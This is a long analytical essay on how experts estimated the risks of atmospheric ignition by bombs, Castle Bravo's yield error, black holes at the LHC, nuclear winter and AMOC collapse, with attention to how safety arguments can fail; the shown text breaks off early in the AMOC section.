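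Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed the worst case wherever they were unsure. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they touch, that each fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and that all this energy stays in the air where the fusion happened. They also calculated a more realistic case, in which electrical repulsion keeps most of the slower nuclei apart. In both cases, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

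The margin was not always comfortable. It shrinks as the air gets hotter, and at about 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees, the losses are only around twice the gains. But no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. The hot region would have to be more than 50 metres in radius, or the products of fusion would fly out of it before giving up their energy. Heating that much air to 10 MeV takes roughly a million times the energy of the Trinity explosion, and the report put the size of the necessary bomb at over 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, X-rays crossing so large a fireball would draw further energy from the electrons they met, and this would quench the reaction within a few hundred metres. (The report added that a fire of that size might still be a worldwide catastrophe, because of the shock and the radioactivity.)

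Exaggerating every uncertain quantity protects a calculation against wrong values, and here it also protected against some omissions. A reaction between two nitrogen nuclei that the physicists had not thought of would matter only if it released more usable energy than the 17.7 MeV they had allowed. The exaggeration did not protect against a different way of burning. They had treated the fire as a simple advancing front, and they conceded a "distant probability" that some less simple mode might keep itself going. They ended by calling for more work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

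Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, remembered the result as more final. In a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314, a contributor to Physics Forums, he recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible" and had put the question to rest. But according to Wiescher and Langanke's article in Physics Today, the fear persisted throughout the test programme, as bombs grew to ten times the power of Trinity and beyond.

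The tests provided little evidence about whose forecast was right. Suppose that before Trinity one physicist had put the chance of ignition at one in a million and another had put it at one in a hundred. When the air did not ignite, the odds favoring the first estimate over the second would have risen by only 1%. Trinity also stayed far below the temperatures at which the margin was thin, so it could not check the part of the calculation that most needed testing.

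### Castle Bravo and the lithium explanation

Nine years later, a bomb test did contradict a calculation. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on a coral reef in the Marshall Islands. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, gives the highest predicted yield as 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands more than a hundred miles downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

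The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. The bomb's fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, one of lithium's two stable forms, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium then fuses with deuterium. The designers supposedly treated the other form, lithium-7, as inert, but a fast enough neutron splits it too, producing tritium and a spare neutron. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) accepted this account and used Bravo as their main example of a model that was too narrow, in an experiment run by excellent physicists who knew how much was at stake.

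The history of the measurements seems to support the story. One of the first papers on how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons was published on the day of the test. It gave a cross-section, a measure of how likely a reaction is, of 50 millibarns for one route to tritium. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate of 325 millibarns for the whole reaction, close to the modern value of about 300. Someone who saw a key number rise more than sixfold within five months of the test might reasonably conclude that they had found why the explosion was far larger than predicted.

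In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, ran the Bravo design through the laboratory's modern codes and found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. At their request, colleagues at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, repeated the work with separate codes and got a similar answer. Bates and Chadwick conclude that the lithium story is false. They guess that the early calculations misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, but few documents survive, and they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

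Outsiders cannot easily check this, since the detailed calculation is in an internal report, and the two laboratories presumably rely on much of the same nuclear data. Still, it is better evidence than a plausible story and a coincidence of dates. Wellerstein had doubted the story for a different reason. In a 2013 reply to a reader, he pointed out that the designers were already planning a test based on lithium-7 and expected it to perform poorly, so they could not simply have ignored the isotope.

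The Bravo test therefore showed that the model was wrong but not where, which is the first of the two difficulties Oreskes and colleagues describe. For seventy years the accepted explanation was that the model omitted a reaction. It now looks as if the fault was in a part the designers had included. If so, Ord and colleagues were wrong about the cause, but their example still shows that a careful, high-stakes calculation can be off by a factor of 2.5. An error that large would have eliminated the narrowest safety margin in LA-602, if any bomb could have heated the air to the temperature where that margin occurs.

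### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, smashes protons together at energies of up to 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV). According to some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions, and gravity is much stronger at very short distances than Newton's law implies. If so, the collisions might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, by a process Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. But some had proposed using the LHC to test Hawking's prediction, and critics asked what would happen if it was wrong. A black hole that did not evaporate might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

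In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) see a very strong case that such black holes would evaporate. In quantum theory, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it, and no such law would stop these black holes from decaying. Giddings and Mangano nevertheless assume that this reasoning is wrong and ask whether stable black holes would be dangerous.

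The analysis started from an older argument that doesn't depend on any theory of how the black holes would form. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, produce collisions above 100 TeV when they strike the Earth. These collisions have been making whatever the LHC can make for billions of years without destroying the planet.

The difficulty lies in what happens after the collision. When two cars of equal weight meet head-on, the wreckage stays roughly where it is, but when a speeding car hits a parked one, the wreckage travels down the road. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a few of its black holes might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest. To make a black hole of mass M, it needs an energy of at least

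E = M² / 2m

where m is the mass of a proton and both masses are in units of energy. For the heaviest black hole within the LHC's reach, E is about 100,000 TeV, and the black hole carries nearly all of it away as motion.

A black hole with an electric charge would still stop, because charged particles steadily lose energy as they pass through matter. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop much heavier ones. A neutral black hole is affected only by gravity. It would interact with about one particle as it passed through the Earth, and even the Sun might not stop it. Most of the black holes would be charged when they formed, and nobody has a consistent theory in which they lose their charge but do not evaporate. Giddings and Mangano again assumed the worst case, in which the black holes are both neutral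 and stable. On that assumption, the Earth's survival is not evidence that the LHC is safe.

They turned to denser objects. A white dwarf packs about the mass of the Sun into the volume of a planet, and a neutron star is denser still. Such a star would stop even a neutral black hole, which would then grow at the rate

dM/dt = π r² ρ v

where r is the distance within which it captures matter, ρ is the density around it and v is its speed. To reach a dangerous size, a black hole has to draw in matter from distances much larger than itself. At those distances its inner workings don't matter, and ordinary, well-tested physics governs how fast it grows.

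How fast a microscopic black hole would grow depends on the distance at which gravity changes over to Newton's law. Giddings and Mangano considered the whole range of distances, assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a dense star.

| Distance at which gravity becomes Newtonian | A stable black hole in the Earth | A stable black hole in a dense star |
|---|---|---|
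| Below about 1.5 nanometres | Would outlast the solar system before growing large | Not excluded |
| 1.5 to 20 nanometres | Would outlast the solar system before growing large | Would have destroyed stars that astronomers can see |
| Above about 20 nanometres | Might grow dangerously fast | Would have destroyed stars that astronomers can see |

Any theory in which the Earth would be in danger also implies that white dwarfs and neutron stars could not have lasted a billion years or more, yet many have. The two halves of the argument overlap by more than a factor of ten, which leaves some room for error.

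The argument still depends on several assumptions. Physicists have to know how many cosmic rays reach the stars and what they consist of, because a heavy nucleus divides its energy among many protons and neutrons and so makes fewer black holes than a single proton of the same energy. Giddings and Mangano assumed mostly heavy nuclei, despite growing evidence against this. Enough cosmic rays must also get through the strong magnetic fields of some stars. The black holes have to slow down inside the star as calculated, and gravity has to follow one of the patterns Giddings and Mangano considered, or something like them. The numbers don't automatically apply to a more powerful collider, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) had to do a new analysis, *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, for a proposed collider with seven times the LHC's energy.

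### What survival can show

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a deeper problem with using the Earth's survival as evidence, which is that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Observers will find their planet intact with probability 1 whether such disasters are rare or common, so the Earth's survival isn't evidence for either. Their example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Even if it typically sterilised a region of the universe every 10,000 years, the survivors could look back on billions of years without such a disaster.

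The same reasoning applies to Trinity and every later bomb test, for ignition of the atmosphere, and to the LHC's years of operation. It also weakens the argument that charged black holes must be harmless because the Earth and the Sun are still here. It does not affect the argument from white dwarfs, because if black holes were destroying distant stars, astronomers on Earth would be alive to notice that the stars were missing.

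Tegmark and Bostrom looked for more evidence of this kind. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers have also watched many intact planets pass in front of other stars, and some stars are more than 10 billion years old. But vacuum decay would leave no such evidence, because its front arrives together with the first light from it.

For that case they used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space are destroyed at random, once in τ years on average, a region survives until time t with probability e^(−t/τ). Planets that form late are then less likely to exist at all. The formation dates that observers find for their planets should follow

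f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets would form if there were no disasters. The shorter τ is, the more surprising it is to live on a planet as young as the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that τ is above 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and above 1.1 billion with 99.9% confidence. They rounded this to at most one disaster per billion years. An official safety review for an earlier American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), had suggested that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as the machine. They therefore put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

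Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the date of the Earth's formation does not show this. If planets face a constant risk from the moment they form, a planet that formed late is just as likely as one that formed early to last long enough for observers to evolve, whatever the risk. The factor e^(−t/τ) belongs in the formula only if a disaster can make a region uninhabitable before the planet exists. Wandering black holes and asteroids do not do that.

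I think Kent is right about those cases, but vacuum decay would spoil a region permanently, and the later version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the formation date only for vacuum decay. His second objection is more serious. The thousandfold factor depends on assumptions that the RHIC reviewers thought likely. On their most cautious assumptions the factor was only ten, which would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰. To claim 10⁻¹², one would need to show that the cautious assumptions have less than about a 10⁻¹² chance of being correct, and nobody had shown that.

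### The chance that the argument is wrong

Kent's objection applies to any very small probability that rests on an argument. Giddings and Mangano published no odds, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. Ord and colleagues turned this thought into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the safety argument is sound. Then

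P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument holds. Suppose it is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report had said 10⁻⁴⁰ instead, the total would hardly have changed.

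To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues began with retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions are for honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treated this estimate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws.

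They also divided an argument into its background theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating the planet. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, they looked at hospitals, where staff get 1 to 2% of doses wrong despite having every reason to be careful. They inferred that one mistake per thousand simple calculations was a reasonable guess for risk analysts. An influential paper on the risk of RHIC creating strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, took about 30 steps to reach a figure of less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

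These figures show that P(not A) is far above one in a billion, but little more. Medical papers and drug charts are a doubtful reference class for a calculation that many physicists have checked, and Ord and colleagues allow that the hard sciences may make fewer errors. Some errors also don't affect the conclusion, such as a slip that changes a risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, whereas the formula concerns flaws that mean the argument no longer rules out the catastrophe. Ord and colleagues' best evidence came from collider safety itself. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case ignored observer selection, and their correction also had to be corrected.

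### A guess multiplied by a guess

P(X|not A) is even harder to estimate, because there is no record of what happens when arguments against the end of the world turn out to be flawed. The result depends almost entirely on this probability when the other two numbers are held fixed.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
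| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

In the last row, the possibility of error makes no difference. A flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a forum post that discusses the LHC, gives the example of a lottery in which Bob holds a ticket. The lottery may be fixed, in which case the usual calculation of the odds fails, but there is no more reason to think it is fixed for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance of winning is unchanged.

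Ord and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. More uncertainty could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it, but when the reported probability is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher. They also answered the complaint that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how dropping a pencil could end the world, so dropping it is no more suspect than holding it, and the two risks cancel. The collider is different because people had described in some detail how it could cause a disaster, and switching it off would prevent that.

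They then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the second term must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without an argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

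I think a figure below 0.15% is easier to defend than they suggest, at least for black holes. Even if every argument for safety failed, a disaster would still require gravity to become strong at energies within the LHC's reach, which was speculative. The black holes would also have to form, stay in the Earth and grow quickly. If each of these four conditions had a 1-in-10 chance, the total would be 1 in 10,000. These probabilities are guesses too, and one mistake in the underlying theory might make several of them wrong. But they are guesses about physics that other people can examine separately, which makes them better than a single guess about the unknown. Ord and colleagues had asked for this sort of supporting argument.

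Their formula also applies to their own paper, as they acknowledge. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the total is still

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

or a hundred times the reported risk. A reader can therefore doubt most of what they say and still have reason not to take a figure of one in a billion at face value.

### Arguments that fail separately

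The best way to reduce P(not A), the chance that the safety argument is flawed, is to add a second argument that does not depend on the first. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for doing this. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should at least keep their charge, in which case the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped many of them. If both arguments fail, the survival of dense stars implies that black holes grow too slowly to matter. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. If each had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance that all three would fail is one in a million.

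They are not fully independent. As Giddings and Mangano explain, a black hole would lose its charge by a quantum process much like the one that makes it evaporate, so a mistake about the first could easily be a mistake about the second. If the second argument fails half the time when the first does, the chance of losing all three rises to

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

which is fifty times higher. Most of the protection comes from the third argument, which draws on the ages of stars and on gravity at distances far larger than the black hole, and so has little in common with the other two. It does share their authors, one of whom worked at CERN. Ord and colleagues recommend that separate teams repeat such calculations, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively.

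The physicists of 1946 had no evidence equivalent to the dense stars. Particles had been colliding at LHC energies in nature long before people existed, but there was no natural record of fission bombs exploding in air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could therefore only make their one calculation more pessimistic.

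## Nuclear winter: testing one step by similar fires

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to cool the Earth for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Researchers can test part of this forecast by studying similar fires in oil fields and forests, an advantage over the physicists who worried about igniting the air. But they can't burn a modern city to measure how much soot rises from it.

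### From bombs to harvests

The forecast says what would follow a war, whatever the chance of one, and it runs through seven links.

| Link | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|
| Detonations | Guesses about how leaders would fight |
| Urban fires | Known physics of ignition, but mostly assumption about how fire spreads in a modern city |
| Soot produced | Measurements of small fires, scaled up to cities |
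| Soot lifted above the weather | Models with very few data |
| Time aloft | Mostly known physics, though models differ by a factor of about two |
| Cooling | Known physics |
| Crop loss | Models built for gradual warming, and guesses about trade and behaviour |

The fourth link is the key step. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, which begins between about 10 and 17 km up, because there is no rain there and the air mixes slowly between levels. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by the US Congress, judges that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about the fires that would supply the soot.

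The committee borrows a formula from research on forest fires to estimate how much soot a fire makes. With one more factor, for height, it becomes

soot aloft = A × F × C × e × h

where A is the area burned, F the fuel per square metre, C the fraction of the fuel that burns, e the soot from each kilogram burned, and h the share of the soot that gets above the weather. If each factor could be wrong by a factor of two either way, and the errors were independent, the result would be uncertain by a factor of about 2^√5, or nearly five. But the errors are not independent. More fuel makes a hotter fire, which lifts its smoke higher, so a mistake about F is also a mistake about h.

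### The forecast of 1983

Paul Crutzen and John Birks, two atmospheric chemists, raised the possibility of nuclear winter in 1982. Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan named it and published the first full calculation in December 1983. They assumed a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the National Academies described the fires in their main scenario.

| Fires | Area (km²) | Fuel burned (kg/m²) | Smoke (million tonnes) | Starting height |
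|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centres | 12,000 | 100 | 14 | 5–19 km |
| Other urban areas | 230,000 | 15 | 116 | 1–7 km |
| Forest and grassland | 500,000 | 5 | 80 | 1–5 km |
| Long-burning oil and gas | – | – | 15 | Below 2 km |

About 70 million tonnes of this smoke was soot, the black carbon that absorbs sunlight. City fires produced 46 million tonnes of the soot, and only 3.5 million tonnes of that reached the stratosphere. Most of the smoke therefore began at heights where rain could remove it. According to Discover (1992), the group expected 75 to 90% of it to escape being washed out early, partly because they thought oily smoke would repel water. They calculated that continental interiors might cool by up to 39°C.

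Later studies in the 1980s predicted less extreme cooling but still a catastrophe. None of them had measurements from a burning city. The 1983 group had taken its figures for smoke and lofting from small experimental fires.

### Kuwait, 1991

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, it seemed likely that Iraqi troops would burn Kuwait's oil wells, and several scientists publicly predicted the effects. On 22 January, Carl Sagan told ABC's Nightline that the effects would be much like those of the Indonesian volcano Tambora, whose eruption in 1815 led to a "year without a summer". He thought crop failures in South Asia seemed to be "in the cards". Richard Turco calculated milder effects. According to Discover, he found that a significant amount of smoke might reach the air just below the stratosphere, the Middle East might cool by up to 3°C on average, and a layer of smoke too thin to see would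 spread across the Northern Hemisphere. The main worry was that even slight cooling over Tibet might shut off the Asian monsoon.

Birks told Stars and Stripes (1991) that 300 to 500 wells would have to burn to affect the climate significantly. That many wells would burn 2 million barrels a day and produce a million tonnes of soot in a month. Others expected a much smaller effect. Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist at a California think tank, predicted that most of the smoke would rise only about 3 km, while British and German teams forecast local cooling and a normal monsoon.

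The retreating army set fire to 610 wells, storage tanks and refineries. From mid-May to mid-June, Hobbs and Radke used two research aircraft to measure the smoke (*Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*). The fires were burning 4.6 million barrels a day, more than twice Birks's figure, but emitting only about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, or 100,000 a month. Each barrel produced less than a twentieth of the soot Birks had expected. Even 1,600 km downwind, the aircraft found no smoke above about 6 km, well below the stratosphere, which begins there at about 13 km.

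The smoke did cool the area beneath it. The plume absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight over parts of the Gulf, temperatures in Kuwait were at times about 11°C below normal, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. But the monsoon did not fail. Any small effect on the global climate would have been hard to detect after June, when the volcano Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines.

The 1983 group had relied partly on self-lofting, in which sunlight heats dark smoke, which warms the surrounding air and makes it rise. In Kuwait the midday sun heated the smoke at a rate of about 25°C a day, but the smoke rose only a little further. Hobbs and Radke explain that the fires were too weak to push it through the stable layers of air over the region. Salt from the wells also made the smoke paler than expected. The smoke particles attracted water, so clouds and rain could remove them within days.

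Sceptics could fairly say that members of the group had used their own methods to make a forecast that failed. Hobbs and Radke specifically criticised the amount of soot assumed in the latest nuclear winter calculations. These assumed that 3 to 10% of burning petroleum turns into soot, and petroleum supplied a third of all the soot in them. The share was only 0.3 to 0.6% in the Kuwaiti plumes, and 1.6 and 2.8% in two fires in pools of oil, which are more like what a war would cause. Turco replied that the comparison was "irrelevant" because Kuwait had produced less than 1% of the smoke of a nuclear war, and that television coverage had left out the forecasts' conditions. Defenders of the hypothesis could also point to the stable air, and to the deep cold under the plume, which the theory predicted for places darkened by smoke.

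Turco had already scaled the smoke down before making his forecast, so his point about quantity isn't a good defense of it. The Kuwait fires were evidence against his methods for estimating how much soot oil fires make and how high it rises. But the result for soot was less general than it looked. When oil from the Deepwater Horizon spill burned on the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, one team found that 3.9% of the burning oil became soot and another found 5.3%, according to figures that the National Academies collected. Both figures are within the range that Hobbs and Radke had thought too high.

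How far Kuwait counts against nuclear winter itself depends on how closely an oil well resembles a city. Let q be the probability that the height of the smoke over Kuwait is a fair guide to its height over a burning city. Suppose that, if it is, low smoke had a 90% chance under the sceptics' view and 10% under the 1983 group's, and that otherwise it had a 50% chance under both. The likelihood ratio in the sceptics' favour is then

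[0.9q + 0.5(1 − q)] / [0.1q + 0.5(1 − q)]

This is 9 if q is 1, 2.3 if q is a half and 1.4 if q is a fifth. No measurement in Kuwait could determine q, because q depends on how hundreds of separate jets of burning oil in a desert compare with square kilometres of buildings burning at once, probably in different weather.

### Smoke that sunlight lifted

On 12 August 2017, forest fires in British Columbia created five thunderclouds at nearly the same time, which carried smoke about 11 km up, into the bottom of the stratosphere. Yulsman's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* describes a study of the plume by Pengfei Yu, Alan Robock and others. The plume held about 300,000 tonnes of smoke, including 6,000 tonnes of soot. Sunlight heated the smoke, which rose to 23 km within two months, and satellites could still detect some of it after eight months.

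Around New Year 2020, thunderclouds above burning forests in southeastern Australia did the same with even more smoke. Part of the smoke gathered into a rotating cloud about 1,000 km across, which rose to an altitude of about 35 km over roughly three months.

These plumes were a fair test of self-lofting, which Sagan's team had predicted long before, as Cosmos' *Wildfire smoke ‘supports nuclear winter theory’* points out. The smoke could have settled but rose instead. Yu and Robock also reproduced the rise of the 2017 plume with the climate model they use for nuclear war. Robock told Yulsman that this natural experiment validated the earlier research on regional wars. Michael MacCracken of the Climate Institute in Washington thought the study was well done but doubted that anyone could infer a global food crisis from it. He said nobody knew whether India and Pakistan would fire all their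 weapons at cities, how much fuel the cities held or whether the weather would let the smoke rise.

The fires also differ greatly in scale. A common estimate for the soot from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan is 5 million tonnes, more than 800 times the amount in the Canadian plume.

The smoke began to loft itself only after thunderclouds had carried it high into the atmosphere. The wildfires are more ambiguous evidence of how high a fire can carry smoke by its own heat. Northern forests hold about 7 kg of fuel per square metre, less than most cities, so a fire evidently does not need a city's fuel to reach the stratosphere. But forest fires spread over far larger areas, and those thunderclouds needed the right weather. The 2017 event also put about ten times as much smoke into the stratosphere as any documented before it, so it shows that a fire can do this but is little evidence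 of how often one would.

### One war, two answers

*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock and colleagues, 2007) calculated the effects of a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. Later studies have treated this as a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the fires could produce about 5 million tonnes of soot. The soot would loft itself into the stratosphere, where its mass would decay with an e-folding time of 8.7 years, leaving about a third after ten years. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) reported that the growing season in much of the Northern Hemisphere could shrink by up to 20 days in the first year.

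Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the same war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), modelling the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where weather soon removed it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly at 9 to 13 km, they got roughly the same cooling as the earlier studies.

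The two sides therefore agree about what soot does once it is that high. The wildfires of 2017 and 2020 tested that part, so evidence from their plumes barely changes which side is more likely to be right. Reisner and colleagues even cite large forest fires in support of their conclusion.

| | Toon, Robock, Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
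| Fuel available | 11 tonnes per resident | Estimated from land use |
| Soot per kilogram of fuel burned | 20 g (in a 2019 study) | All the carbon in the fuel |
| Height of the soot before sunlight lifts it | About 9–13 km | Mostly below 12 km |

The soot totals are similar, but the amounts of fuel needed to produce them are very different. At 20 g per kilogram, it takes 250 million tonnes of fuel to make 5 million tonnes of soot. The Los Alamos team assumed that all the carbon in the fuel became soot, so their 3.7 million tonnes needed only about 4 to 8 million tonnes of fuel, depending on how much of it was carbon. On these figures, their fires burned between thirty and seventy times less fuel. The National Academies call the assumption a worst case for the given fuel. That is true of the amount of soot but not of the height it reaches, because the heat that lifts it comes from the fuel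 burned.

The other side's figures are open to question too. Building fires produce an average of about 7.7 g of soot per kilogram of fuel, which would reduce the 5 million tonnes of soot to about 1.9 million. The rule of 11 tonnes of fuel per resident gives 110 kg per square metre in a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre. That is plausible compared with Hamburg in 1943, which had about 156 kg, but high compared with Hiroshima, which had 39 kg, or with American cities, where a survey found 14 to 21 kg.

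*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) also traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire. Wagman and colleagues at Livermore simulated the war again in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. According to ZME Science, they got both results: fires in dense city districts would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect.

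Ross (2025) notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have mostly found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He attributes much of this difference to their institutions' interests. He may be right about the motives, although the Livermore result doesn't fit the pattern neatly. Knowing the scientists' motives wouldn't tell us how much there is to burn in Karachi or Delhi, but people can measure that.

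A little of that work has been done. Surveyors found an average of 30 kg of fuel per square metre of floor in homes in Kanpur, India, and 32 kg in offices in Islamabad. If buildings with 30 kg per square metre of floor have four storeys and cover 40% of the ground, the district holds about 48 kg per square metre of ground. With two storeys and 30% cover, it holds 18 kg. Researchers have estimated that a firestorm, a fire so intense that it draws in wind from all sides, needs at least about 40 kg, so ordinary differences in building height and ground cover between neighbourhoods could determine whether one forms.

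### What the National Academies asked for

The committee published its findings on 25 June 2025. It ran no models of its own and did not say which side was right. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every stage from the first detonation to the harvest, and that nobody can precisely predict the consequences of any particular war because data and validated models are lacking. The National Academies note the paradox that governments most need to know about the human decisions and responses that are hardest to predict.

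The committee doubted the obvious analogues too. Cities that burned in the Second World War had different materials, layouts and fire protection, so they may be poor guides to modern ones. Researchers in the 1960s had used those fires to work out when a firestorm forms: besides enough fuel, half the buildings must be alight at once, over more than 1.3 km², in a wind below 3.6 metres per second. The committee knew of no climate study that had applied these criteria. Most assume that every bomb starts a mass fire, which it considered unlikely. (The criteria are themselves fragile, because the minimum for fuel is simply the estimate for Hiroshima.)

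Its recommendations on fire come down to measuring the factors in the formula one at a time:

- map the fuel in cities and check the maps against buildings and their contents;
- run experiments on how fires start, spread and consume fuel, including fuel under rubble, to find upper and lower limits;
- work with firefighters to sample the smoke from real fires in cities and suburbs;
- collect observations of smoke plumes to test models that include moisture and clouds.

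It also proposed a series of comparisons in which different groups run their models on the same inputs and pass the range of results to those who model the next stage. If the Los Alamos fire model and rival models were given the same inputs for a district of Karachi, any difference in the height of the smoke would come from the models. Agreement would be less informative, because they might all omit the same process.

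A United Nations panel expects to publish an assessment in 2027, the first UN study of the subject since 1988. The experiments could greatly narrow the range of estimates for fuel and soot. They can help less in estimating how high the smoke would rise, because even the smallest firestorm on the committee's list, at Darmstadt in 1944, covered nearly 4 km², which is too much of a city to burn in an experiment.

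## Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation: dating an event from warning signs

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north through the Atlantic. The water cools on the way, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. Global warming might shut it down. Researchers studying nuclear winter have to look for fires that resemble burning cities, but forecasters can look for warning signs in the AMOC itself because it is already running. Two researchers have used such signs to estimate a date for its collapse without modelling the ocean in detail.

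### Why the circulation might stop

The AMOC carries salt north, which helps its water sink. If rain and meltwater dilute the surface of the northern Atlantic, less water sinks, the flow weakens and less salt arrives, which makes the surface fresher still. Past a tipping point, this feedback could make the circulation collapse. Reducing the fresh water to its earlier level might not restart it.

*Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic recorded in bivalves* lists the likely effects if the deep sinking stopped: a colder North Atlantic region, a more seasonal climate in Western Europe, more extreme weather and shifts in rainfall around the world. *Connecting complex and simplified models of tipping elements* adds changes to the monsoons and the carbon cycle.

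Climate records from the last ice age suggest that the circulation has switched abruptly before, but there are no direct measurements of how it happened. The key step is crossing a threshold, and nobody knows where it lies. Scientists have measured the flow continuously only since 2004. The review *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations and their predictability* cites an estimate that just detecting a decline would take 29 to 67 years of such measurements.

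### Slower recovery as a warning

A ball in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a push. As the bowl gets shallower, the ball takes longer to return and wanders further from the centre. Many systems behave this way as they approach a tipping point. The simplest description is a linear model,

dX = −λ(X − μ)dt + σdB

where X is the state of the system, μ its normal value, λ the rate at which it recovers, and σ the strength of the random shocks dB. Two quantities that anyone can calculate from a record of X then depend on λ:

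variance = σ²/2λ

autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

The autocorrelation is the correlation between measurements taken a time Δt apart.

| Recovery rate λ, per year | Variance | Autocorrelation over one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5σ² | 0.37 |
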